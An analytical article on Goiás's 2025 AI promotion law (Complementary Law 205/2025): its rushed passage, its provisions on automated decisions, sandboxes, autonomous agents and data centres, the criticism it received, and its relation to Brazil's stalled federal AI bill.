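# Goiás's 2025 artificial intelligence law and the question of who may regulate AI in Brazil

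## How Goiás came to pass an AI law in May 2025

Complementary Law 205/2025 (the "Goiás law") is a statute of the Brazilian state of Goiás that sets out a policy for promoting artificial intelligence (AI). Ronaldo Caiado, then the state's governor, signed it on 19 May 2025. Its 79 articles cover subjects including the freedom of private companies to build AI, public services, schools, health care, farming and data centres.

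Goiás is in the centre-west of Brazil and surrounds most of the Federal District, which contains the national capital. It has about seven million people and a large farming economy. Caiado, a surgeon and former senator on the political right, had governed it since 2019. The state capital, Goiânia, is home to CEIA-UFG, the AI centre of excellence at the Federal University of Goiás. Its coordinator, Eliomar Araújo de Lima, said at a congressional seminar in the city in November 2025 that the centre had more than 800 researchers. Carneiro and Fernandes summarised the seminar for the federal Chamber of Deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

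Brazil had no national AI law when Goiás acted. The Senate had passed a bill, PL 2338/2023 ("the federal bill"), on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024), but the Chamber, the lower house, had not yet voted on it.

A complementary law is a type of Brazilian statute that needs a majority of all members of a legislature to pass, while an ordinary law needs only a majority of those present. In the 41-seat Legislative Assembly of Goiás (Alego), a complementary law therefore needs 21 votes. The name does not mean that the law complements federal rules. Constitutions reserve this form for certain subjects, but Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has held that a complementary law does not outrank an ordinary one, so the form gives the Goiás law no extra weight against federal legislation.

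### Six days from filing to signature

The governor's bill reached Alego on Tuesday 13 May 2025 as process 11324/25, according to the entry *Brazil* in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Caiado signed it the following Monday, and a supplement to the Diário Oficial do Estado de Goiás, the state gazette, published it the same day as *Lei Complementar nº 205* (2025). In those six days, including a weekend, the deputies considered the bill in committee, voted on it and sent the final text to the governor. They approved it unanimously, according to an op-ed in O Popular, a Goiânia daily.

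It is less clear who drafted the text. Before the end of May, the state's attorney general published a legal defence of the law, *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205* (Oliveira, 2025), which goes through it almost chapter by chapter but does not name a drafter. A bill this long and detailed must have existed in some form well before 13 May, so the six days cover only the assembly's work on it. In one small sign of hurry, the finished text gives the policy two official names. The title calls it a policy of *fomento* (promotion) of innovation in AI, while article 1 calls it a policy of *estímulo ao desenvolvimento* (stimulus to the development) of innovation in AI.

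### What the state wanted

Article 1 of Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205* (2025) gives the policy four aims:

- to drive sustainable technological development, competitiveness, research, technical training and the use of open-source AI
- to protect fundamental rights in relation to AI
- to promote safe and beneficial uses of AI within the state government's own powers
- to consolidate Goiás as a strategic centre of innovation in Brazil

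Only the second aim is purely about protection. The first and fourth are about growth, and the third is about the state's own use of AI.

Open-source AI means systems whose code and models others may inspect, run and adapt. The state executive must prefer them in its own projects unless the responsible agency gives a technical reason not to. Oliveira said the reasons for this preference were competitiveness, security, the ability to audit systems, and "technological sovereignty", by which Brazilian officials usually mean less dependence on foreign suppliers.

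To argue that AI could improve public services, Oliveira quoted with approval from the 2021 national AI strategy, which presents AI as a way for governments to overcome bureaucratic obstacles and tight budgets. The federal science ministry wrote the strategy after a public consultation that drew more than a thousand contributions. Oliveira then attributed the Goiás law to the "inertia" of the Union (the federal level of government) in regulating AI as a whole.

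At the end of the same document, Oliveira wrote that the law gives potential investors legal certainty, makes regulation predictable, and would stay valid even if Congress later passed a national AI law. This was the opinion of the state's own lawyer, published within days of the law's signing and before any court had considered the matter. Whether it is correct depends on how the Constitution divides powers between the Union and the states.

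Caiado was blunter about wanting a lighter law than the federal bill. At a business forum in Brasília, the governor called the bill outdated because the European Union, which he considered its real creator, was already giving up on the model. According to Pati and Rocha (2025), in *Os desafios dos data centers*, he also said the federal bill would build a car with a brake and no engine, whereas Goiás was building "something that has an engine and a brake". He pointed to investment in the state and to more than 600 startups there. He overstated the change in Europe. The EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and despite pressure in Brussels to soften it, the EU had not withdrawn it.

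The governor's account of the law is hard to reconcile with the attorney general's. Oliveira described a modest measure that regulates the state's own administration, funds programmes and creates no general regime for AI in Brazil. Yet the same note recommended the law as a benchmark for future national legislation, and Caiado presented it as better designed than the federal bill. A law modest enough to stay outside federal powers can replace only a small part of what the federal bill would do.

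### In what sense it was the first

Oliveira called the law pioneering, and the state attorney's office later repeated the claim in a notice published by the Governo de Goiás, calling it the first policy of its kind in the country. However, Brazil's first state law on AI was passed almost four years earlier.

Ceará, in the north-east, enacted a general AI law on 11 August 2021. *Lei nº 17.611*, by state deputy Queiroz Filho (2021), has only four articles. It requires AI systems, and the companies that develop them, to protect users' data, treat users equally, remain under human management and supervision, and avoid inciting hatred or violence. Article 3 makes companies with headquarters in Ceará, or with systems in use there, responsible for how their systems operate and for any damage. The law has no supervising authority, fines or budget, which may be why few people remembered it in 2025.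 It was still in force in July 2025, two months after Goiás acted, when another Ceará deputy, Diniz (2025), filed a bill to amend it, *Altera a redação e acrescenta dispositivos à Lei Estadual nº 17.611*.

The southern state of Paraná enacted an AI law less than seven weeks before Goiás. Estado do Paraná's *Lei nº 22.324* (2025), signed on 2 April, adopted a plan of AI guidelines for the state executive. It also set up a collegiate body to monitor and report on the government's AI projects, and added AI to the name of the state's innovation department. It mentions private companies mainly as partners for pilot projects.

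| State | Date of law | Articles | Whose AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceará | 11 August 2021 | 4 | Companies and AI systems operating in the state |
| Paraná | 2 April 2025 | 19, plus annexes | The state executive |
| Goiás | 19 May 2025 | 79 | The state administration and the private sector |
| Santa Catarina | 5 September 2025 | 12 | The state administration only |

Goiás was therefore first only in a narrow sense. Of these states, it was the first to adopt a full policy for promoting AI across its economy, with funding instruments, infrastructure and supervised trials alongside rules for the government's own systems. It was not the first to legislate on AI or to address companies. The older Ceará law goes further on companies in one respect, because it covers their responsibility for damage. Oliveira said Goiás had deliberately left that subject out because civil law falls under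 the Union's authority.

The broad approach has not become standard. Santa Catarina's deputies had worked on a bill since 2024, and the text they approved in August 2025, the Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de Santa Catarina's *Autógrafo do Projeto de Lei nº 049/2024*, expressly excludes private companies and individuals. In Maranhão, state deputy Carlos Lula proposed a policy whose opening aim matches the Goiás text almost word for word, except that it has "scientific research" instead of "research" and "professional training" instead of "technical training". The Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão's *Projeto de Lei* (2025) has no exact date, but Goiás is the likely source of the wording.

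### Praise and criticism

The London newsletter LatinNews presented the law as a political gesture, headlining its report of 22 May "Goiás passes AI law in snub of federal proposal". The report, *BRAZIL* (2025), opened with the state's hope that rules on AI would give it a competitive advantage and make the technology safer for public and private users. "Snub" is a fair description of the politics, but the federal proposal was still a bill and had no legal force.

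In Goiás, the op-ed in O Popular praised the state for deciding to lead the change instead of keeping up with it, but said the law would make sense only if it reached the people at the base of the economy. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, Lima, the CEIA-UFG coordinator, told the November seminar that the law was among the state's pioneering steps, then criticised the federal bill as a text that "protects well, but innovates little". Lima had an interest in the law, which creates a state computing centre for open-source AI in collaboration with CEIA-UFG.

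In July 2025, three scholars published the most substantial criticism the law received in its first months, *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025). They argued that people were wrong to present the Goiás law as an alternative to the federal bill. They called it deregulation and compared it with Texas's efforts to attract Silicon Valley companies. In their reading, the law wrongly puts the rights of developers and operators before those of the people AI affects. It devotes two chapters to attracting data centres and hints at simpler environmental rules for them, without clearly reserving computing capacity for Brazilian industry or universities. A unit inside the governor's administration would enforce the law, which they thought left enforcement open to political interference. They warned that if Congress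 copied the model, Brazil would export data and natural resources and import systems unsuited to its conditions, and they cited faulty facial recognition already in use in Goiás.

The point about institutional independence is hard to answer and, if anything, understated. The unit in question, an ethics and innovation council inside the state government office, is advisory, so it is doubtful whether the law has an enforcement body at all. The point about rights is weaker because it rests on a shortened quotation. The cited chapter covers the rights of "users and non-users" as well as those of developers and operators, though it is unclear how much users and non-users get.

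The critics also had a stake. Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the Senate's commission of jurists on AI, whose work led to the federal bill. Virgilio Almeida, another critic, had co-written a book on algorithms as social institutions that Oliveira had quoted two months earlier to show how advanced the Goiás law was.

### The Agência Pública investigation

The harshest account of how the law came about appeared more than a year later, in an August 2026 article by the investigative news agency Agência Pública. The article, *Candidato à Presidência, Caiado transformou Goiás em laboratório de leis* (Costa, 2026), called Goiás a laboratory of laws for Big Tech in its headline. It reported that the state had pushed through two laws, in 48 hours each, on AI, data centres and critical minerals, all subjects still before Congress. According to the article's summary, the bills were of interest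 to Google and Amazon and advanced without debate.

The dates are consistent with the charge of speed. A bill filed on 13 May could have cleared the assembly by 15 May and then waited over the weekend for the governor's signature. That schedule would leave little time for serious debate in the chamber before the unanimous vote, though consultation could have taken place before the bill was filed. By contrast, according to Bioni and colleagues, the federal bill spent a year and a half in the Senate and went through several public hearings and four substitute texts. One of the Goiás law's own principles is the continuous involvement of civil society, universities, business and the public in making AI policy, and six days allowed for very little of that.

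It is harder to settle whether the law served large technology companies. Its incentives for data centres clearly suit the firms that build them, and Google and Amazon are among the largest, but its preference for open-source AI in state projects puts sellers of closed systems at a disadvantage. A company's interest in the law also doesn't show that it helped draft it.

In May 2025, before the accusation was made, Oliveira argued that Congress's failure to reach a conclusion on AI was incompatible with the speed of technological progress. This is the closest thing to an official defence of the pace. It gives a reason for a state to act soon, but does not explain why the deputies could not have taken a month.

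By the time the investigation came out, Caiado was running for president. Brazil's Constitution requires a governor who seeks another office to resign six months before the election, and by June 2026 Daniel Vilela was governing Goiás (Reynol, 2026, *Governo de Goiás aposta em banco digital próprio e nova estatal*). In late July, during his campaign, Caiado met with the national associations of broadcasters and newspapers. He then spoke in favour of a legal framework for AI, criticised the federal government's proposal, and said that Brazil must hold those who misuse the technology to account (Bernardes, 2026, *Caiado defende marco regulatório para IA e critica proposta do governo*).

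## What the law says

Most of the Goiás law's articles give tasks to the state government, and some bind private companies. Brazilian drafters write *deverá* ("must") for a duty and *poderá* ("may") for a power the government need not use. The text that Estado de Goiás published also has many verbs in the plain future tense, such as *promoverá* ("will promote"). These are duties in form, but most are so vague that it would be hard to prove the state had broken one.

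### Private companies and the people they deal with

Article 6 allows the private sector to develop, operate, sell and use AI systems in Goiás for lawful ends. Companies did not need this permission, since in Brazil a private party may do whatever no law forbids. The article's more important provision requires the state government to treat any intervention in private dealings over AI as exceptional and subsidiary. It cites the federal economic freedom law of 2019 and a state law of 2024 for that principle.

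Article 7 allows audits of AI systems only when they are "absolutely necessary" for governance and control and technically feasible. It does not specify who decides what is necessary. If nobody can usefully inspect a system's internals, the alternative is to test it from outside on an adequate sample of cases and to study its documentation and its development and training history.

Article 9 prohibits anyone from developing or using AI with a purpose contrary to fundamental rights, public order, the principles of the democratic state or the security of its institutions. The ban depends on the system's purpose, so it would not cover a hiring tool built for an ordinary business reason, even if the tool turned out to harm people's rights.

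The main protections for individuals are in article 8, on automated decisions. It gives people a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination, and a right to know in advance, free of charge and in plain terms, that a system is in use and what it is for. There are three exceptions:

- systems used only for security, cyber defence or military purposes
- systems that take no part in decisions, or whose decisions do not affect anyone's legal position
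- cases where a human takes the final decision, even if AI supplied the reports or predictions behind it

It is unclear whether "security" in the first exception includes policing. If it does, the article would not apply to facial recognition that only the police use. A later paragraph uses the narrower term "public security", so the drafters may have meant something else here.

This chapter gives users more rights than non-users. Paragraph 2 gives "users" a right to learn the relevant facts behind an automated decision that significantly affects a person's interests. The law does not define "user". The term presumably covers someone who applies for a service through an app, but probably not someone whom a company scores without any contact, who would have only the general rights at the start of the article.

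### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a shop assistant in Goiânia applies for a loan through a bank's app, and the bank's AI system refuses it within seconds, with no employee involved.

The bank should already have told her that an automated system would make the decision. After the refusal, she may ask which facts the system relied on. The bank might answer that it had recorded a monthly income of R$2,400, two late payments in the past year and three changes of address. Paragraph 6 of article 8, which mentions access to credit as an example, lets her learn and contest all the factual elements of the assessment and ask for a review. If one of the late payments was someone else's, she can say so and ask the bank to look again. The law sets no deadline for the bank's reply and does not require a human to do the review.

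She has no right to learn how the system used those facts, because paragraph 3 excludes its programming, rules and underlying reasoning. The bank does not have to tell her how much a late payment counts, what score an applicant needs, or why moving house made her a worse risk. She can correct a false fact, but she has little means of showing that the system gave too much weight to a true one. Paragraph 6 requires risk analyses to rest on empirical evidence that makes their conclusions reasonable, but nothing in the article clearly entitles her to see that evidence.

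If the system produces the same score but a bank employee reads it and then refuses the loan, the third exception applies, and none of article 8 protects the applicant. She loses the right to advance notice, to the facts and to a review. Read literally, the exception also removes the article's protection against discrimination, although other laws still forbid it. The exception requires human "deliberation", which suggests that the employee must really consider the case. But the law sets no minimum, and a bank could try to avoid the article by having someone approve each refusal.

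Paragraph 6 also limits what counts as discrimination. It allows statistical risk analysis in credit, insurance, health and public security, and forbids "only" discrimination based on ethnicity, religious belief, or sexual and gender orientation. The list leaves out age, disability, health, social origin and political opinion. It doesn't mention race or colour separately from ethnicity, and it is doubtful whether "gender orientation" covers ordinary discrimination against women. The paragraph also doesn't address indirect discrimination. If the bank marked down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and most people there belonged to one ethnic group, it could argue that its criterion was address, not ethnicity.

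In practice, the applicant would do better to rely on federal law. Brazil's general data protection law, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), known as the LGPD, also lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, explicitly including credit decisions. The bank must then explain the "criteria and procedures" it used, which goes further than the facts alone. It may withhold trade secrets, but if it does, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The right to a review has the same weakness as the Goiás law, because it does not apply when a person makes the decision. She has a right to see the data the bank holds about her regardless of who made the decision, and she can complain to the national authority or to a consumer protection body.

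Federal law is also stricter about the data behind a credit score. The credit register law, *Lei nº 12.414, de 9 de junho de 2011* (2011), forbids registers from recording people's social and ethnic origin, health, genetic information, sexual orientation, or political, religious and philosophical views. The Goiás list omits several of these.

### The state as a user of AI

The preference for open-source AI in state projects appears in three places, each with a different exception. Under article 4, an agency needs only a technical reason to choose something else. For public purchases, article 15 requires a preliminary technical study showing that open models for the task do not exist or are not good enough. However, the article 15 preference is only one of several measures that a future incentive programme "may" include, so it is weaker than it looks.

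The third version, article 57, is in the chapter on education and training, where a purchasing officer could easily miss it. It requires the state's AI systems to be auditable where technically feasible, and preferably open source with public documentation. An agency that wants an exception must justify it and submit it to NEI-IA, the ethics and innovation council, for prior analysis. The article does not require the council's approval.

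None of these articles defines an open model. Article 3 refers to free source code and to both "permissive and non-permissive" licences. A model published with limits on commercial use might therefore qualify as open.

Article 12 gives people more protection than the loan applicant gets when a state agency uses AI to make a decision about them. The agency must give reasons for the decision even if AI made it, and must set up its systems to supply the reasons for each decision, prediction or recommendation. The person may contest any of these, and a human must decide the appeal. AI may help prepare the appeal, but the human must examine the grounds of the original decision and settle the final reasoning. The agency still has these duties if an official makes the first decision. As with the loan, though, the reasons cover only the facts, and the agency need not explain the algorithm.

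The law requires human review before any decision that affects access to essential public services takes effect. This is probably its strongest safeguard, because it could stop a wrongful refusal before it did any damage. But it depends on the state executive to define, by regulation, which services count as essential. The law also leaves the deadlines and procedures for appeals to later rules.

Private companies that provide public services under a concession or similar agreement must follow the same chapter "where applicable" (article 13). Companies in open competition, or without a formal agreement with the state, are exempt. Companies whose selection process began before the law took effect are also exempt (article 74), so many existing concessions could run for years without these duties.

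### Autonomous agents and AI in devices

The law's most demanding rules for private companies are in chapter IX, which covers two types of technology. Article 39 defines autonomous agents as systems that can make their own decisions and act without continuous, direct human supervision while interacting with people, other systems or their surroundings. Its examples include systems that can carry out financial, commercial or administrative transactions. The definition is broad enough to cover both an assistant that shops for its user and an automated trading program.

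Article 41 creates a sandbox for these agents, in which the state temporarily relaxes specific legal and regulatory barriers and lets the agents deal with real users. To take part, a developer must:

- limit the agent's goals, capabilities and field of action in advance
- provide human oversight, including a "kill switch" for immediate intervention in an emergency
- tell the public what the agent can do, what it is for and how it works
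- obtain users' informed consent beforehand

The law does not list the barriers that the state may relax. It is also unclear who runs this sandbox, because the articles that put NEI-IA in charge of a sandbox refer to a different, permanent one. NEI-IA may, however, certify agents that complete the trial successfully. Under article 43, a certified agent can operate in Goiás with "reinforced legal certainty" and simpler regulatory treatment. The law does not define these benefits, so a developer cannot know what it would gain from certification.

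Outside the sandbox, article 44 sets minimum duties for all autonomous agents. They must make clear to users that they are artificial and can decide on their own, and they must have effective human supervision to identify possible harm to fundamental rights. Independent, accredited auditors must also check their safety and ethics periodically. The audit rule applies when agents operate "in the form" described in the supervision rule, which could mean all agents or only those that might affect fundamental rights. The law does not specify who accredits the auditors. The minimum duties do not include a shut-off switch, although an agent is likely to reach more people after its trial than during it.

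Article 46 covers "Edge AI", or AI built into physical devices and able to run locally without a constant connection to the cloud. Its examples include medical equipment, self-driving vehicles, household appliances and wearable devices. Under article 48, developers, operators and distributors must tell users that the AI is present and what its limits are, and must keep clear technical documentation. They must also provide strong encryption, automatic security updates and vulnerability alerts. Devices in critical areas such as health, public security and transport need periodic independent audits. Humans must be able to intervene, including by remote shutdown in an emergency where technically feasible.

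Taken literally, these rules lead to odd results. The distributor of a robot vacuum cleaner that contains AI has detailed security duties, while a company that offers medical advice through a cloud chatbot has none under this article. Even a device that works entirely offline must receive automatic updates. The rules are also hard to reconcile with article 7, which allows audits only when absolutely necessary. The most likely reading is that the legislature has already decided that the audits in articles 44 and 48 are necessary.

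These duties are hard to reconcile with the attorney general's description of the law as modest. *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205* summarises the sandbox conditions for agents but omits the duties in articles 44 and 48.

### The advisory council

Article 29 requires NEI-IA to have at least eight members, all unpaid and each with an alternate. Four represent the state executive: the state government office (SGG), the SGG's information technology department, and the departments for science and the environment. The others come from CEIA-UFG, the technology business sector, a civil society organisation and independent AI research. The SGG chairs the council.

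The council must have equal numbers from the public and non-state sectors. The minimum membership meets this rule only if CEIA-UFG, part of a federal public university, counts as non-state. Otherwise the public sector has a five-to-three majority, and the governor must appoint more non-state members. The state bodies, CEIA-UFG and the business sector propose their own representatives, and a public selection process fills the civil society seat. The law provides no method for choosing the independent expert, which leaves that choice to the state executive.

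The state must consult NEI-IA on six subjects, including research funding, data centres, training and sandboxes. The council also writes ethical guidelines for the state's own AI, makes recommendations on contracts and investments, and monitors whether agencies follow the open-source preference.

Besides advising, NEI-IA regulates and supervises the permanent sandbox, certifies projects and autonomous agents, and sets priorities for the state's shared computing centre. It cannot order companies to stop using a system, demand documents from them or fine them. Companies therefore have little reason to deal with NEI-IA unless they want a certificate or a place in a trial.

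The council's independence is also limited when it reviews the state's own work. It must publish an annual assessment of the computing centre. The SGG manages the centre through its technology department and runs it with CEIA-UFG, and all three have seats on the council.

Article 31 gave NEI-IA 90 days from the law's publication, until 17 August 2025, to adopt its internal rules. The Estado de Goiás' *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025* (2025) named members to the council almost two months after that deadline.

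### Promoting AI in the state

The permanent sandbox (articles 32–38) is open to startups, other companies, universities and research centres with innovative AI projects of any kind. Projects that use open-source software and models get extra weight in selection. NEI-IA sets the entry criteria, time limits and transparency conditions, and must publish periodic reports on results and difficulties. As with the sandbox for agents, the law does not specify which rules may be relaxed for participants.

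Article 23 declares data centres and other strategic digital infrastructure to be of public interest. The state may then offer tax breaks and credit, simplify procedures, give projects priority in state environmental licensing, and designate preferred zones according to their energy, water and connections. Priority in licensing could mean only a faster decision under the same standards. The law leaves federal and municipal rules in place. Article 68 requires attention to a data centre's water and energy use, but it qualifies several requirements with phrases such as "when possible" and "when applicable", and sets no limit on either.

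The law favours powering data centres with biomethane, a gas made from organic material such as manure and crop waste. This would link the new data centre industry in Goiás to the state's long-established farming industry. The state may give tax, credit and regulatory incentives to companies that run mainly on biomethane, but the law does not require data centres to use any minimum share of it, or to use it at all.

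The State Centre for Open Computing and AI is meant to give researchers, students, startups and smaller companies access to advanced computing power, either free or through partnerships. This partly addresses Bioni and colleagues' complaint about computing capacity. However, the law does not guarantee these users any particular amount of computing power, and it does not require private data centres to share theirs.

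In schools, the state must run a programme called *IA nas Escolas* ("AI in Schools"). Before regulating it by decree, the governor must hold a public consultation and get the state education council's approval. Article 75 also amends the state's education law, adding basic knowledge of AI to compulsory subjects such as mathematics and science. In public health, the state may use AI for diagnosis, disease surveillance, hospital management and distributing medicines. Patients have a right to information about its use in consultations and tests, within limits that the state health department sets. The health chapter does not require a doctor to make the final decision.

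The split between duties and options is easiest to see across these programmes:

| Subject | What the state must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Prefer it in public projects and create an incentive programme (arts. 4, 15) | Fund development and give tax incentives to companies that adopt it (art. 15) |
| Data centres | Promote their arrival and favour renewable energy (arts. 23, 25, 69) | Give tax breaks, credit and licensing priority (art. 24) |
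| Computing centre | Assess it continuously and publish annual reports (art. 53) | Commit money, staff and equipment (art. 52) |
| Training | Study whose jobs automation affects and plan their return to work (art. 55) | Create or support regional training centres (art. 56) |
| Schools | Run *IA nas Escolas* and report on it every year (art. 62) | Train teachers and equip experimental classrooms (art. 61) |
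| Health | Be transparent with patients and publish results (arts. 64, 66) | Use AI to improve services (art. 63) |

Most of the spending is in the right-hand column. Article 77 requires the state executive to provide the money and staff for everything in the law, but only as far as the budget allows. A government could therefore meet most of its firm duties with reports, rules and consultations while spending very little on AI.

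### What the law leaves out

The law defines autonomous agents and Edge AI but not AI itself. The omission matters little for the freedom in article 6, but a lot for the duties that follow. In the loan example, the bank might argue that article 8 does not apply because its system is an ordinary scoring formula, with fixed points for income and late payments. This argument does not arise under the LGPD, which covers automated processing of any kind.

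The law also has no category of high-risk AI. It sets stricter rules for certain technologies and for devices in a few critical areas, but no general method for sorting systems by the harm they could do. Such a method would be hard to reconcile with article 2, which forbids authorities from presuming that lawful technologies still in development are risky.

The law contains no fines or other penalties, and it names no authority to investigate breaches. A distributor that sells a device without the security features in article 48 faces no penalty under the law itself. A buyer could still cite the article in a lawsuit or a complaint to a consumer body, and a court might take it into account. The same is true of the ban in article 9, which is severely worded but has no enforcement procedure.

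The law does not settle who pays when an AI system causes damage. Someone injured by a self-driving vehicle in Goiás would therefore have to rely on the federal civil and consumer codes, although a breach of the state's safety duties might help show fault.

The conference paper *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás* praised the law's principles but found no specific budgets, implementation timetables or measurable criteria for judging results. It called for independent audits and accessible public reports. The criticism is mostly fair, although the law already requires many reports. Article 76 also requires the state to open a public consultation on the policy's effectiveness after four years, in May 2029, and send the findings to the legislature. Since the law sets no targets, the reviewers will first have to decide what counts as success.

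## The federal bill and the limits of state power

The federal bill began in 2022, when the president of the Senate set up a commission of jurists to help senators combine several AI bills into one text, as the Senado Federal later recorded. One of those bills, PL 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber. The jurists wrote a new text instead, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed their text in 2023, after the commission had worked for a year (Zanatta and Rielli, *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*, 2024).

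Some in the industry still prefer the older bill, PL 21/2020. Rodolfo Fücher, vice-president of the software association ABES, told the Goiânia seminar in November 2025 that the bill relied more on principles and took account of existing laws, according to Carneiro and Fernandes.

A temporary Senate committee worked on the new text from August 2023. Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's opinion on a bill. Brasil de Fato reported that senators proposed nearly 200 amendments. One would have given employers' confederations three seats in the new regulatory system, and another would have removed the rules on copyright (Senado Federal). The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. It went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

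### Two years in the Chamber

A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil (2025)). The first took place the day after Caiado signed the Goiás law. The committee's schedule, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), called for the rapporteur's opinion by 25 November and a committee vote by the end of the year, but neither happened.

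In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress a companion bill, PL 6237/2025. It would create a national AI system coordinated by the national data protection authority (ANPD), as TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) explains. The Senate text already had a similar system, but the Constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise federal agencies. The companion bill was probably meant to prevent a later challenge on that ground. Baumert's *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* (2025) described the two bills as parts of one national strategy.

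The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then agreed with its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to have an opinion on 19 May 2026 and a floor vote on 27 May, but they missed both dates. On 9 June Motta said that the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

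The bill was still there on 23 November, when Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blamed the delay on a group of deputies aligned with the technology companies. According to Leitão, the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and then strip the bill of its substance, leaving the hard subjects to later regulation. The law firm TozziniFreire attributed the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. The two accounts are compatible, since disagreement makes it easier for a lobby to delay a vote. According to Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, Ribeiro has argued for lighter duties on AI and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip.

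In early December 2026 the Chamber passed PL 4675/2025, which the press calls the "PL das Big Techs", and it went to the Senate (Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). The bill is about competition in digital markets and is separate from the AI bill.

If the Chamber changes the AI bill significantly, the Senate must vote on it again. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* predicted that a bill not approved by August 2026 would probably slip to 2027, and that now looks right. The bill should at least carry over to the next Congress because, under its rules, the Chamber does not shelve bills from the Senate when a new legislature begins.

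### How the two texts differ

The federal bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Article 13 bans systems of "excessive risk", those whose possible benefits cannot make up for the damage to fundamental rights. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, notes that the article's list of banned systems can grow but not shrink. Most of the bill's duties apply to a lower class of high-risk systems, which includes many that help decide who gets a job, a university place or an essential service.

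| Subject | Goiás law | Federal bill, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | None | Excessive risk (banned), high risk, and the rest |
| Developers' duties | For autonomous agents and AI in devices | Mostly for high-risk systems, including impact assessments and human oversight |
| People affected | Notice of automated decisions; users may also learn the facts behind them | Notice for everyone; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems |
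| Liability | Not covered | Existing civil and consumer law, with help for victims on proof |
| Regulator | An advisory council | A national system under the ANPD |
| Penalties | None | Fines and other sanctions |

The fines could reach R$50 million or 2% of annual revenue, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*.

The bill's liability rules have become milder. In the 2023 text, a supplier or operator had to repair any damage in full however autonomous the system was, and the system's risk class determined the type of liability (Campos Thomaz (2023)). The Senate's version mostly keeps the ordinary rules of the civil and consumer codes. Under article 37, however, judges reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof too hard. A patient injured after a faulty AI diagnosis might then not have to prove what went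 wrong inside the software, and the company would have to show that its system was not at fault. Fücher objected at the Goiânia seminar that this article would create legal uncertainty.

Other speakers there complained about cost. Joel Matos of the Instituto Euvaldo Lodi, an industry body, criticised compulsory impact assessments, their full publication, and identical duties for companies of every size. Some of this criticism is fair, since an assessment that a bank can afford might be a serious expense for a five-person startup. But the Goiás law regulates companies most closely in its duties for autonomous agents and AI in devices, and those duties also apply regardless of company size.

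### The ban on presuming risk

Article 2, item X, of the Goiás law forbids public authorities from adopting "any type of presumption of risk" about lawful technologies that are still in development or not yet in use. The federal bill takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the bill, a new program for sorting job applications can be high-risk before anyone has used it, because of what such programs do. Its developer must act on that classification even without evidence that this particular program has harmed anyone.

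The original text of the Senado Federal's bill, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), also listed prevention and precaution among its principles. Precaution means acting on a plausible danger before there is proof of it. At the seminar, Lima, the CEIA-UFG coordinator, argued instead that the level of risk should be set *a posteriori*, or after the fact.

The case for the Goiás rule is that officials are bad at predicting which technologies will be dangerous, and a wrong prediction can block a useful product before anyone learns what it could do. The case against it is that some harms are hard to undo, and a rule adopted a year later does little for someone wrongly denied a job or a hospital bed.

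In practice the conflict may be smaller than it looks. An impact assessment arguably checks for risk rather than presuming it. If so, a state agency could still ask for one. The ban also stops applying once a technology is in use. A state law cannot bind federal authorities, so the ANPD could classify a system as high-risk in Goiás as it could anywhere else.

### A reply to the jurists?

Article 76 of the Goiás law requires a public consultation. Its last two paragraphs, which have little to do with that consultation, bar public authorities from forming single-profession commissions on AI "for legislative and regulatory purposes", and give commissions made up only of lawyers as the example. They require commissions on AI to include the various segments of "Brazilian society" instead.

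This is almost certainly a reply to the Senate's commission of jurists. A state law would otherwise have little reason to single out lawyers, or to refer to Brazilian society when its subject is a state policy. But the paragraphs can bind only Goiás's own authorities. Goiás cannot tell the Senate whom to consult, and the commission had finished its work more than two years earlier.

The criticism behind them has some merit, since engineers, doctors and workers know things about AI that jurists do not. But by the time Goiás acted, the federal bill had also been through a Senate committee and public hearings, so it was no longer the work of jurists alone.

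### The refused loan under the federal bill

For someone refused a bank loan, the most important question about the federal bill is whether it classes credit scoring as high-risk. The 2023 text did, but by May 2024 the Senate's draft had left credit scoring out. Idec (2024), a consumer protection institute, asked senators to put it back.

If the final law treats her bank's system as high-risk, she could get an explanation of the refusal, contest it and have a human review it. The right to an explanation would also cover a system's recommendations and predictions, so the bank could not avoid explaining the refusal by having an employee approve the score. That would close the widest gap in article 8 of the Goiás law.

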